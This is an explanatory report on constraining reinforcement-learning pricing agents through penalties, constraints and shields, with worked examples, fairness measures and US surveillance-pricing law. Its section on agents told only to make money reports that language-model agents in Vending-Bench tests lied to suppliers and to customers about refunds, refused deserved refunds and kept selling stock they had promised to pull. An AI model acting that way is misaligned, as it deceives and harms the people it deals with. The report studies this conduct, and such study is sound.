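# Constrained reinforcement learning and action shielding for pricing agents

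## How a pricing agent learns, and how it comes to exploit customers

A pricing agent is software that sets prices by a learned rule. It observes market conditions, such as how much stock remains, posts a price, records who buys, and adjusts the rule so that later prices earn more. One way to train such an agent is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Airlines, hotels, cruise lines and fashion retailers already vary their prices over a selling season, so a program that can find good prices from sales data alone appeals to them. But the prices that earn the most may break the law, or customers might resent them if they knew what others paid.

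Researchers have three main ways to restrict a pricing agent. A penalty lowers the agent's score whenever its price breaks a limit. A constraint leaves the score unchanged and trains the agent to keep its average violation below a set level. A shield is a separate component that checks each price before customers see it and blocks or replaces forbidden ones. This section follows an agent with none of these safeguards to show why they are needed.

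### Pricing as a sequence of decisions

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The running example from here on is a small simulated market from *Fairness-Constrained Dynamic Pricing via Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao, Wood, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

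A monopolist has 50 units of a perishable product and 30 periods in which to sell them. In each period, one customer arrives from each of two groups, and each customer wants at most one unit. The state is the pair (units left, current period), so there are 51 × 30 = 1,530 states. The action is a pair of prices, one for each group, anywhere from 1 to 10. The reward is the revenue from that period, and units left over at the end are worthless. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing the two prices in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total revenue over the 30 periods.

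A customer who sees price p buys with probability

D(p) = e^(a−bp) / (1 + e^(a−bp)),

where a sets how keen the group is to begin with and b how quickly a higher price puts it off. Group 1 has (a, b) = (5, 0.6) and group 2 has (2, 1). At a price of 5, a group 1 customer buys 88% of the time and a group 2 customer about 5% of the time. The agent has no access to any of these numbers. All it gets is its own prices and the resulting sales.

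Suppose that in period 1 it posts 7 to group 1 and 3 to group 2, and only the group 1 customer buys. The agent stores the state (50, 1), the prices (7, 3), the reward of 7 and the next state (49, 2). Qiao and colleagues use an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of neural network on such records. The first, the critic, estimates Q(s, a): the total revenue to expect from posting prices a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves that estimate towards

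r + Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′).

Here r is the revenue just earned, s′ is the next state, and a′ is a pair of prices that the policy π draws in that state. The last term is a bonus for staying unpredictable, with a weight α of 0.1 in this market. The second network, the actor, is the policy, and training shifts it towards prices to which the critic assigns high values. Over many seasons, sales in late periods affect the estimates for earlier periods, one step at a time.

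Dynamic programming, an older way to solve the same problem, works backwards from the last period to compute the best price in every state, but it needs the demand probabilities in advance. Reinforcement learning replaces those probabilities with sampled experience, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. In Rawat's simulations, the exact calculation generally matches or beats the learned answer where it is feasible. Learning is worth using when nobody knows the demand curves, or when there are too many states and prices for a computer to enumerate. Qiao and colleagues gave up on the exact solution with only five customer groups.

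### The prices that earn most

With two groups, the best prices are within reach of pencil and paper. What follows is a calculation made here from the published parameters.

Assume for the moment that stock never runs short. Then a sale today costs nothing tomorrow, and the seller can treat each group and each period separately. Expected revenue from one customer is p·D(p). The slope of the demand curve is −b·D(1 − D), so setting the derivative of revenue to zero gives

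p = 1 / (b(1 − D(p))).

Write w for e^(a−bp). Then 1 − D = 1/(1 + w), the condition becomes bp = 1 + w, and because bp also equals a − ln w,

w + ln w = a − 1.

The best price is (1 + w)/b, and it brings in revenue of w/b. For group 2, the right-hand side of the equation is 1, so w is exactly 1. For group 1, the right-hand side is 4, so w is about 2.926.

| | Best price | Chance of a sale | Expected revenue per period |
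|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6.54 | 0.745 | 4.88 |
| Group 2 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Both | gap of 4.54 | 1.245 sales | 5.88 |

At 5.877 per period, the total over 30 periods is 176.3. Qiao and colleagues report 176.28 using dynamic programming on the full problem, including the stock limit. Ignoring the limit makes almost no difference because these prices sell about 37 units in a season, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Selling all 50 would require a season about three and a half standard deviations above average.

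So group 1 pays more than three times what group 2 pays for the same thing in the same period. In the formula, a smaller b means that customers tolerate higher prices, which raises the best price. Qiao and colleagues treat the less price-sensitive customers as the disadvantaged group because low sensitivity may correlate with race, gender or age. An agent could therefore charge a protected group more without being given any protected characteristic, as long as it has some grouping of customers that correlates with one.

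Without any limit on its prices, the learned agent earned 171.20 per season, about 3% less than this optimum, and left even wider gaps between the groups than the exact solution did. The exact solution involved no learning and still has the gap, so the gap comes from the objective, and any competent method of maximising revenue will produce it.

The reward is price times sales for group 1 plus price times sales for group 2, with no term that compares the two prices. A sale at 6.54 adds 6.54 regardless of who pays it or what the other customer paid. Resentment can't reduce revenue in this market and thereby teach the agent restraint, because each group's demand depends only on its own current price. Customers never learn what others paid or remember last week's prices. Customers of a real shop do compare and remember prices, but an agent whose state holds only stock and time couldn't connect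 a drop in sales in June with a price gap in March.

Whether the price gap wrongs anybody is a separate question, and its effects are less one-sided than the word "exploit" suggests. If the seller had to charge both groups the same price, the best choice would be about 6.40, for revenue of about 148.5 per season. Group 1 would pay 14 cents less than the price above, but only roughly one in eighty group 2 customers would buy. Charging the groups different prices earns the seller about 28 more, and its main effect is that group 2 gets served at all. The case against the gap therefore has to rest on something outside the model, either a law against charging by group or the loyalty of customers who find out. Qiao and colleagues set their agents a maximum gap of 2 or of 1, which is milder than requiring equal prices and gives a different balance.

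### Trial prices are real prices

An agent that always posted the best price it had found so far would never find a better one. It has to explore by posting prices whose results it can't yet predict. In soft actor-critic, the policy outputs a centre and a spread for each group, and the posted price is drawn at random from the distribution they define. The bonus in the training target rewards the agent for keeping the spread wide while its predictions are still uncertain.

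Trying out prices in a simulator uses only computing time, but in a shop real customers face each trial price. By the same kind of calculation as above, an untrained agent that draws both prices uniformly at random from 1 to 10 would post a gap larger than 2 in about 60% of periods and larger than 1 in about 79%, in either direction and for no commercial reason. It would also earn only about 119 per season, a third less than the optimum. A limit that applies only to the finished policy would not protect the customers who came during training.

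A pricing agent might need many selling seasons to learn. Razumovskiy and Karenin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, trained three common algorithms on simulated seasons, ten independent times for each training length from 40 to 2,000 seasons. In their simplest market, with one product and ten units of stock, all three did much worse after 40 to 100 seasons than a method that estimated demand from random trial prices and then applied dynamic programming. One algorithm came near that method's revenue after 200 to 400 seasons and a second by 1,000 to 2,000, but the third never did. Their market differs from the two-group one, so the counts don't carry over directly, but they give a rough sense of scale, and 1,000 seasons of 30 days would take 82 years.

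No retailer can train from scratch on live customers at that pace. The practical options are to train the agent on old sales records or in a simulator, and Rawat lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the method's main limits. These options spare customers the wildest trial prices, but they don't change the agent's objective. A simulator built from sales records has no customers who write angry posts about price gaps unless its builder adds them. An agent that keeps adapting after launch also keeps exploring, though more gently.

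### How far learned pricing has gone

In the best-known field test, from 2019, Liu and colleagues tried deep reinforcement learning on Tmall.com, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, first offline on Alibaba's records and then in live experiments. Qiao and colleagues, who summarise the work, report that the learned prices clearly outperformed those set by the marketplace's own specialists, and that agents that could pick any price in a range did better than agents that chose from a fixed list. The test shows that the method can work on real shoppers, but it is much harder to tell how many firms use it today. Rawat includes marketplaces among the fields with real deployments, but describes the evidence from practice as narrower than the rest of the literature. Qiao and colleagues tested their own agents only on synthetic customers. Firms with profitable pricing systems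 have little reason to publish them, so the shortage of published examples is only weak evidence that few firms use the method.

The newer and better documented cases involve a different kind of agent, a large language model with written instructions to make money. It reads reports, writes emails and sets prices by reasoning in text, and is not trained on the shop's revenue. In the first half of 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put a version of the model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits from the machine and avoid bankruptcy. At first, staff exploited the agent by talking it into steep discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000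 in total sales by that month.

In 2026 the company went further and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop with two human employees in the city's Cow Hollow district (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). The founders describe the shop as an experiment in what such agents can handle and treat retail margins as secondary. The shop has real customers and real prices, though on a tiny scale.

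*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Visa's research arm, had 11 language models choose products and prices for 24 simulated customers with hidden tastes, against three rule-based rivals. The best agent made $2,976, less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have earned. Thompson sampling, a simple statistical learning rule, made $1,426 and beat nine of the 21 model configurations. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, have since had several successors, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents, but the study's definition of a mistake is still relevant. It splits lost profit into sales the agent should have won and sales it won at too low a price, and calls the latter "underprice regret". By that measure, every dollar that a customer might have paid but kept is an error to correct. This accurately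 describes profit maximisation, and the revenue reward in the two-group market follows the same logic.

### Agents told only to make money

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which agents can mistreat customers without harming real people. A language model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints, including demands for refunds. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end, so a refund can only lower its score, even when the customer deserves one.

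Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most of them, and GPT-6 Sol kept selling stock it had promised to pull. The report covers six solo runs per model and four games in which the models competed. All three models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, cut the prices it had paid by about a fifth and presented them to a new supplier as its old supplier's price list. The testers sensibly counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

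A refused refund is weaker evidence of exploitation than a lie, since some customers who ask for refunds aren't owed them. An earlier report, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, says that three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) lied to customers about having paid refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove how a model would behave in a live business.

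In these tests, scoring agents only on profit allowed cheating but did not make every capable agent cheat. GPT-6 Astra worked under the same scoring and, in Andon Labs' words, "never lied". It also earned the most, averaging $15,515, against $9,235 for Opus 5.5, which refused refunds. Opus 4.8 stopped lying about refunds and earned less than its predecessors, but it also underperformed on a robotics test from the same lab, which suggests a more general weakness.

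The differences between these models presumably come from their earlier training. A language model has already learned something about what a refund is and why people are owed one, even if it acts on that unreliably. A pricing network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns which prices are good only from the revenue that follows. In the two-group market, any limit on the gap between 6.54 and 2.00 therefore has to come from whoever builds the system.

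## Which legal and trust limits can be written as a rule on prices

Restricting a pricing agent requires turning the restriction into a test that a program can run. A rule such as "no more than 10% above the price before the storm" takes one line of code. A rule such as "no personal data" is much harder to test, because the same price could come from a lawful or an unlawful calculation.

The right method therefore depends on what information is needed to check a limit. A shield can enforce limits that depend only on the proposed price, as well as those that also depend on earlier prices or purchases if it keeps a record of them. Limits on averages and totals are better handled with a budget, because no single price breaks them. Limits on data and conduct require controlling what goes into the pricing system or how the firm deals with its competitors.

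### Limits on the price itself

California's law against price gouging, section 396 of the state's Penal Code, can be written almost directly as a shield. For 30 days after officials declare an emergency, sellers of food, fuel, building materials and certain other goods may not charge more than 10% above their own price just before the declaration. The seller can calculate this ceiling once, as 1.1 times the old price, and it stays fixed for the 30 days.

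In the two-group market, group 1's best price was 6.54, so the ceiling would be 7.19. Suppose a storm makes that group keener to buy and raises the parameter a in its demand curve from 5 to 7. The best price is then 9.16. An agent that tracks demand well would try to raise its price to that level, and a shield would stop it at 7.19.

The statute also allows a seller to exceed the 10% ceiling if it can prove that its own costs rose, although the law still limits its markup. A shield that enforces only the ceiling will therefore block some lawful prices. To use the exception, a firm has to connect the shield to its supplier invoices.

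A maximum gap between groups is just as easy to test. Qiao and colleagues' limit of 2 requires the two groups' prices to satisfy |p₁ − p₂| ≤ 2. Choosing the limit is harder. None of the laws on personal data described below contains such a number, so a firm that adopts one has to choose it itself.

### Limits that depend on earlier prices or purchases

British insurers used to attract customers with cheap first-year quotes and then raise the price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority has barred home and motor insurers from quoting an existing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. A £400 renewal quote is therefore lawful under this rule only if the insurer would quote an equivalent new customer at least £400.

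To check a renewal quote, the insurer has to run its pricing system twice, once for the real customer and once for a hypothetical new customer with the same risk who came through the same sales channel. The renewal quote can't exceed the new customer's quote. Running a learned pricing policy twice takes little computation, but the limit changes whenever the policy changes, and an insurer can satisfy the rule by charging new customers more.

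Other rules limit how often or how fast a price may change. Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, a petrol station must hold its price for 24 hours. A firm worried about its reputation might set itself a similar limit, for example that no price may rise by more than 0.50 from one period to the next.

If the permitted prices depend on the previous ones, the state must include those prices as well as stock and time, or the model is no longer Markov. With prices in steps of 0.10, there are 91 × 91 possible price pairs, so the two-group market grows from 1,530 states to about 12.7 million. That many states is manageable with a neural network but would be difficult with a table of values.

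Early choices also matter more. An agent that cuts group 1's price to 1.00 in a clearance sale would need 12 periods to raise it back to 6.54 in steps of 0.50. Every price along the way would be permitted, but the seller would still lose a good part of the season.

### Limits on averages and totals

The Affordable Care Act requires American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premium income on medical care and quality improvement, or 85% for large employers' plans. No single premium can break this rule. Regulators average the figure over three years, and insurers that fall short pay rebates. An insurer can't know when it sells a policy whether it will meet the requirement, because that depends on how many people get ill.

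A limit on an average gives an agent more room than a limit on every period. The two-group market is an example, using the published demand curves and ignoring the stock limit. If the gap between the two groups' prices may never exceed 2, the best prices are about 5.75 and 3.75, which earn about 159 per season. If the firm promises only that the gap will *average* no more than 2, the best plan is to charge both groups 6.40 in 42% of periods and to charge 6.00 and 2.55 in the other 58%. The average gap is still 2, and revenue rises to about 162.

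A small gap does the seller little good, because a group 2 customer buys only about 15% of the time at 3.75. The seller does better to give up on that group in some periods and use the saved allowance to charge it a very low price in others. So an agent that optimises well against the average would post a gap of 3.45 in more than half of all periods, and the average would not reassure a customer who saw two of those prices side by side.

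Not every total is out of a shield's reach. The sum of the gaps over a season depends only on posted prices, so a shield could keep a ledger and refuse any gap that would take the sum above 60. Customer retention is different. A firm might want 90% of this year's customers to buy again next year, but whether they do is up to them, and the agent can influence it only through many prices over many months. The natural way to write such a limit is as an expectation,

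E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₀] ≤ d,

where c is some cost in each period, such as the number of customers lost, and d is the most that the firm will accept.

### Four measures of fairness that can't all hold

Researchers have several formal measures of fairness in pricing, which also differ in the information they need. D₁ and D₂ are the probabilities that a customer from each group buys. S₁ and S₂ are the groups' expected surplus, which is the average amount by which customers value the product above its price, counting zero for those who don't buy. With the demand curves used here, S(p) = ln(1 + e^(a−bp)) / b. The tolerated difference is δ, in the measure's units.

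- Price fairness: |p₁ − p₂| ≤ δ. The groups pay similar prices.
- Demand fairness: |D₁(p₁) − D₂(p₂)| ≤ δ. The groups are about equally likely to buy.
- Utility fairness: |S₁(p₁) − S₂(p₂)| ≤ δ. The groups benefit about equally.
- Time fairness: |pₜ − pₜ₋₁| ≤ δ. Each group's price stays close to its price in the previous period.

A shield can check price fairness from the two proposed prices alone, but to check time fairness it also needs the previous prices. Demand and utility fairness depend on the demand curves, which the agent doesn't know. A shield could check them using estimated curves, but its guarantee would then be only as good as the estimate. In practice a firm would measure demand and utility fairness over many customers, which turns them into limits on averages.

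These measures can conflict. Suppose a regulator wants equal prices and equal demand in the two-group market. Equal demand means 5 − 0.6p₁ = 2 − p₂. If both prices are p, then 0.4p = −3, so p = −7.5. No positive price satisfies both conditions. Allowing a price gap of 2 doesn't help, since equal demand would then require a price of −4.50 for group 2. If prices must be at least 1, equal demand requires a gap of at least 5.67, wider than the 4.54 an unconstrained seller would choose.

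The table gives the best prices under each rule when the tolerance is zero, calculated from the same demand curves.

| Rule | Group 1 pays | Group 2 pays | Price gap | Demand gap | Surplus gap | Revenue per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 2.00 | 4.54 | 0.25 | 1.59 | 176.3 |
| Equal prices | 6.40 | 6.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 148.5 |
| Equal demand | 7.08 | 1.25 | 5.83 | 0 | 0.76 | 169.8 |
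| Equal surplus | 8.03 | 1.00 | 7.03 | 0.19 | 0 | 153.3 |

Requiring equal prices triples the gap in demand, because group 2 buys almost nothing. Requiring equal surplus sets group 1's price at 8.03, which takes away the extra benefit its customers get from valuing the product more. Qiao and colleagues treat these customers as disadvantaged, yet the rule leaves them worse off than having no rule.

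Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) prove in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* that, even in simple settings, a seller can't fully satisfy more than one of the paper's fairness measures, which include price, demand and surplus. An instruction to "make the agent fair" is therefore incomplete until someone chooses a measure, and no training method can make that choice.

### Limits on data and conduct

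Most of the new American law on pricing software restricts how a seller arrives at a price. The National Law Review groups these laws by the data involved. Laws aimed at collusion restrict the use of competitors' data, and laws aimed at unfairness restrict surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses customers' personal data to decide what they pay. A seller can break a surveillance pricing law without any contact with a rival, as a briefing on Mondaq points out.

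Maryland passed the first state ban on surveillance pricing in April 2026. Connecticut followed on June 4 (EPIC, *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban*, 2026), and New Jersey's governor signed a third ban on July 23 (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). Seattle became the first city with a ban in early October, when its mayor signed a grocery pricing law (Lynch, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, 2026).

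The law in New York is less settled. The state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). New York City's council passed its own ban on surveillance pricing on November 12 by 44 votes to 5. A November 24 briefing from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), describes both bills as still awaiting signature. The city's bill will probably become law because the mayor supports it and, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), it takes effect without his signature unless he vetoes it within 30 days.

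| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law § 349-a | In force since November 10, 2025 | Sellers must disclose prices that an algorithm set with personal data |
| California, AB 325 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Pricing algorithms that two or more firms share and that use competitors' data |
| Connecticut, Public Act 25-1 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Software that sets rents from competitors' private data |
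| Maryland, House Bill 895 | In force since October 1, 2026 | Large food shops and delivery services using personal data to raise an individual's food prices |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Signed July 23, 2026 | Surveillance pricing |
| Seattle, Fair and Transparent Pricing ordinance | Signed in early October 2026 | Surveillance pricing by large grocers |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-130 | Starts July 1, 2027 | Surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services; disclosure by most other online sellers that use it |
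| New York City, Int. 891-A | Passed; unsigned on November 24 | Surveillance pricing by anyone selling to customers in the city, from one year after enactment |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Passed; unsigned on November 24 | Surveillance pricing generally, from 180 days after enactment |

In the earlier example with prices of 6.54 and 2.00, group 2 could consist of students. Under the New York City bill, a shop may offer a discount to students who identify themselves, if it discloses the terms and gives the discount to everyone who qualifies. It may not infer from their browsing that they are students and lower the price for them. The prices, the gap and the customers are the same in both cases, so a shield that receives only the two prices cannot distinguish them.

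A limit on the price gap is therefore a poor substitute for these laws. It can allow unlawful prices, because even a one-cent difference based on inferred data is surveillance pricing. It can also block lawful prices, because Maryland and Connecticut both exempt price differences that reflect real differences in cost.

A price check can't capture everything that matters in the legal definitions. Connecticut's definition covers prices customised for "a consumer or group of consumers". Maryland's legislators dropped similar words from an earlier draft, leaving a ban on using personal data to raise the price for a single consumer. A Maryland grocer that charged an entire segment of customers more might therefore escape the ban, though another clause restricts the use of data on protected characteristics. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) also confirms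 that the ban applies only to higher prices, and only for food that is exempt from sales tax.

Calling a price "higher" requires a baseline, and so does the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", which Connecticut will require from many online sellers. Measured against 6.40, the best single price for everybody, group 1 pays 14 cents extra and group 2 gets a discount of 4.40. If the shop declares group 1's price of 6.54 to be its list price, nobody pays extra. A pricing network doesn't compute a baseline when it sets a price, so the firm has to define one.

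More formally, let x stand for a customer's personal data and s for everything else the agent observes. A ban on personal data then requires

π(p | s, x) = π(p | s, x′)

for every price p and any two customers' data x and x′. This describes the whole policy, including prices for customers who never turn up. An auditor could test it by changing x and looking for a change in the prices. It is simpler to keep x away from the agent altogether, which is roughly what Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz advise when they tell businesses to separate pricing inputs from marketing profiles.

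Deleting customers' names isn't enough to comply with the One Fair Price Act, which, as Mondaq quotes it, covers any data that someone could reasonably link to a particular customer *or device*. That could well include a phone's battery level. The two-group agent never observes personal data, but another program has to assign each customer to a group before the agent sets a price. If that program uses browsing histories, keeping personal data out of the agent's inputs doesn't make the pricing compliant.

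The New York City bill goes further and gives customers a right to find out which personal data a seller considered in setting a price, and how. A log of inputs is enough to show which data were considered. It is harder to explain how a neural network used them, and a shield's record of blocked prices doesn't help with that. Fines are up to $1,000 per violation, and each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation.

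A firm can't tell from its own prices alone whether it complies with laws against shared pricing algorithms. California's AB 325 covers pricing methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data, when they form part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price. To check its compliance, a shop has to ask its software supplier who the other clients are and whose data the software uses. Separate agents may also come to collude without shared software.

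Along with its ban on surveillance pricing, New Jersey imposed a blunter restriction, a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Shops without these labels can still change their prices, but staff have to replace paper labels by hand.

Some of this law may not survive in court. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that a federal judge blocked New York's ban on rent-setting algorithms, treating price recommendations as commercial speech, and that the city's bill may face the same challenge. According to WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*, New Jersey's main business association raised an economic objection, warning that the state's law could end some loyalty programmes and coupons, while the governor insisted that discounts were safe. In the two-group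 market, a single price shuts out most of group 2, which gives the association some support.

Bans on using personal data also do not limit the general level of prices. The sponsors of the One Fair Price Act, writing in Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, blame personal data for an 84% rise in profits at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023), which reports the ZipRecruiter pricing experiment, gives a different breakdown. Finding the best single price for everybody raised profit by 55%, and personalisation added a further 19% on top of that. Personalisation left customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% of them paid less. On those figures, an agent with no personal data could still have made most of the extra profit.

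### What customers put up with

A lawful price can still lose customers. The best-documented recent case is Instacart, an American grocery delivery app. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published an investigation in which nearly 400 volunteers checked the same items at the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest, according to IBTimes UK. In one Seattle supermarket, the same basket ranged from $114.34 to $123.93, a difference of about 8%, according to The Blaze's *Seattle votes to ban grocery 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

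Politicians have used the case to argue for bans on surveillance pricing, and New Jersey's governor repeated the investigators' estimate that a family could pay $1,200 more a year. The investigators extrapolated that figure from the price differences and did not track a family's spending for a year. Instacart said that it had assigned prices at random without personal data, and the investigators found no meaningful link between the prices and the shopper characteristics they examined. A rule that everyone gets the same price would therefore have prohibited these tests, while a ban on using personal data to set prices probably wouldn't have. Seattle's ordinance seems to contain both, since FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'* describes a requirement that posted prices be equally available to all shoppers.

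A pricing agent that sets a new trial price for each customer does what Instacart did, and Instacart stopped all its item price tests within weeks of the report. An agent could instead give every customer the same trial price and change it from week to week. That removes the price differences between customers, but prices will fluctuate more and the agent will learn more slowly.

Research on fairness suggests that people judge the reason for a price as much as the price itself. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, while 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a rise in the wholesale price of lettuce. These are opinions about hypothetical shops, so they don't show how people would act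 when buying, but they suggest that no list of permitted prices will match customers' sense of fairness very closely.

*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. Some of them bought a product and later saw it on sale for less. Those customers bought less from the retailer afterwards, and the effect was largest among its most valuable customers. A price cut can therefore also reduce later purchases, and an agent that clears old stock at the end of every season would have to take this into account.

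Rathore and Tiwari (2025) model perceived unfairness as something that accumulates until the seller loses sales. A simple version, with constants invented for illustration, shows what follows for enforcement. Let U be the customers' resentment and g the price gap, and suppose that customers tolerate a gap of 2, that a tenth of their resentment fades each period, and that they leave once it passes 15:

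Uₜ₊₁ = 0.9 Uₜ + max(0, gₜ − 2).

A steady gap of 4.54 adds 2.54 to customers' resentment each period and drives them away after the ninth. If the same gap occurs only every other period, resentment peaks at about 13.4 and customers stay. They also stay under a steady gap of 3, where resentment levels off at 10. Whether a gap of 4.54 is safe today therefore depends on what the seller charged in the preceding weeks.

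If the firm could measure U, this would be an ordinary history-dependent limit, and a shield could enforce it by refusing any gap above 17 − 0.9U. But resentment doesn't appear in the sales data until customers start to leave, and complaints and surveys measure it only roughly. A cautious firm could cap the gap at 3.5, which is safe in this model regardless of history, though sometimes stricter than necessary. Otherwise, the firm can set a retention target and train the agent to meet it on average, then learn from customer losses whether the target was right.

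## The case for putting the limit in the reward

In the two-group market with a maximum gap of 2, penalty shaping (training with a penalty) changes the agent's reward to

r − w·φ(e), where e = max(0, |p₁ − p₂| − 2).

Here r is still the period's revenue, and the rest is the penalty for breaking the limit. In the penalty, e is the excess gap, w is the weight, and φ sets how the penalty grows with e. If φ(e) = e, the penalty is linear and the agent loses w for each unit of excess. If φ(e) = e², the penalty is quadratic. A flat penalty is the same for every violation, however small.

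Nothing else about training has to change. A learning algorithm needs only a number after each period, so a firm can add the charge to soft actor-critic, a table of values or any other method with a line of code. The firm doesn't need a model of the market either, because it can compute the gap from the two prices. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue for improving the single reward, because a constrained method also requires a cost signal, which can be as hard to specify as a reward, and a new learning objective to go with it.

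An agent trained with a penalty can also learn to plan around the limit. Suppose a cap of 2 on the gap between two prices takes effect in period 20, and neither price may move by more than 0.50 per period, so the gap can narrow by at most 1.00 per period. If the agent still charges 6.54 and 2.00 in period 18, a gap of 4.54, it can't avoid a violation in period 20, even though its prices in period 18 broke no rule. The penalty in period 20 lowers the critic's estimates for period 19 and then for period 18, just as late sales raise the estimates for earlier periods. So the agent learns to start narrowing the gap in time, provided that its state includes the previous prices.

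*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in systems without randomness, there is always a finite penalty on failure that makes the best policy avoid failure wherever that is still possible. This policy performs as well as the best safe policy. Any larger penalty also works, but designers often can't compute the smallest one that is enough.

A penalty also suits objectives that can be met to different degrees. Customers don't suddenly become angry when a gap passes 2.00. If they mind a gap of 4 more than a gap of 3, a penalty that grows with the gap describes the firm's problem better than a cut-off does.

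### Fairness as part of the score

Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, built an early agent of this type at the data-analysis arm of the Spanish bank BBVA. They measured equality with Jain's index, which network engineers use to judge how evenly a system shares out its capacity. If n groups pay average prices g₁ to gₙ, the index is

J = (g₁ + … + gₙ)² / (n·(g₁² + … + gₙ²)).

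Jain's index equals 1 when every group pays the same average price, and falls towards 1/n, where n is the number of groups, as one group's price becomes much larger than the others. For two groups with average prices of 6.54 and 2.00, the index is 0.78.

The index is awkward for pricing because it scores the same gap as fairer when prices are higher. Prices of 1 and 3 score 0.80, while prices of 7 and 9 score 0.98, so an agent could look fairer by charging everybody more. Maestre and colleagues fixed this by replacing each average price with its distance below the highest price allowed. If that maximum is 10, prices of 1 and 3 score 0.98, and prices of 7 and 9 score 0.80.

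The reward for each offer adds two bell curves:

r = βₚ·exp(−(p − p*)²/σₚ) + β_f·exp(−(f − f*)²/σ_f).

The first term depends on p, which is the offered price on a scale from 0 to 1 if the customer accepts and −0.5 if the customer refuses. The second term depends on f, the adjusted index. The starred values are targets, the βs weight the two terms, and the σs set how quickly the reward falls with distance from a target. Before each offer, the agent observes the customer's group and the current index, so it can correct an imbalance caused by earlier offers. The second term is a bonus for hitting a target, so the agent also loses reward for being fairer than the target.

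The simulated customers came from four groups. The first tolerated high prices, and the second didn't. The third was more likely to buy as the price rose, as if customers took a high price for a sign of quality, and the fourth bought half the time at any price.

| Aim | Index reached | Expected revenue | Average prices, groups 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 0.62 | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
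| Revenue and an index of 0.75 | 0.76 | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Revenue and an index of 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 0.99 | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |
| None (random prices) | 0.97 | 1,179 | 5.4, 5.5, 5.4, 5.5 |

The agent came within 0.02 of both intermediate targets and lost 9% and 18% of its revenue. That is decent evidence that a firm can choose a balance between revenue and fairness through the reward. But at an index of 0.88, group 4 still paid more than three times as much as group 2. Random pricing scored 0.97 because random prices average out to about the same for every group, even though two individual customers could get very different offers.

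### A soft limit on things the seller has yet to learn

A seller that hasn't yet learned its customers' demand curves can't guarantee demand fairness from the first day. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) handles such cases with a soft constraint, which the seller may violate but incurs a penalty for violating.

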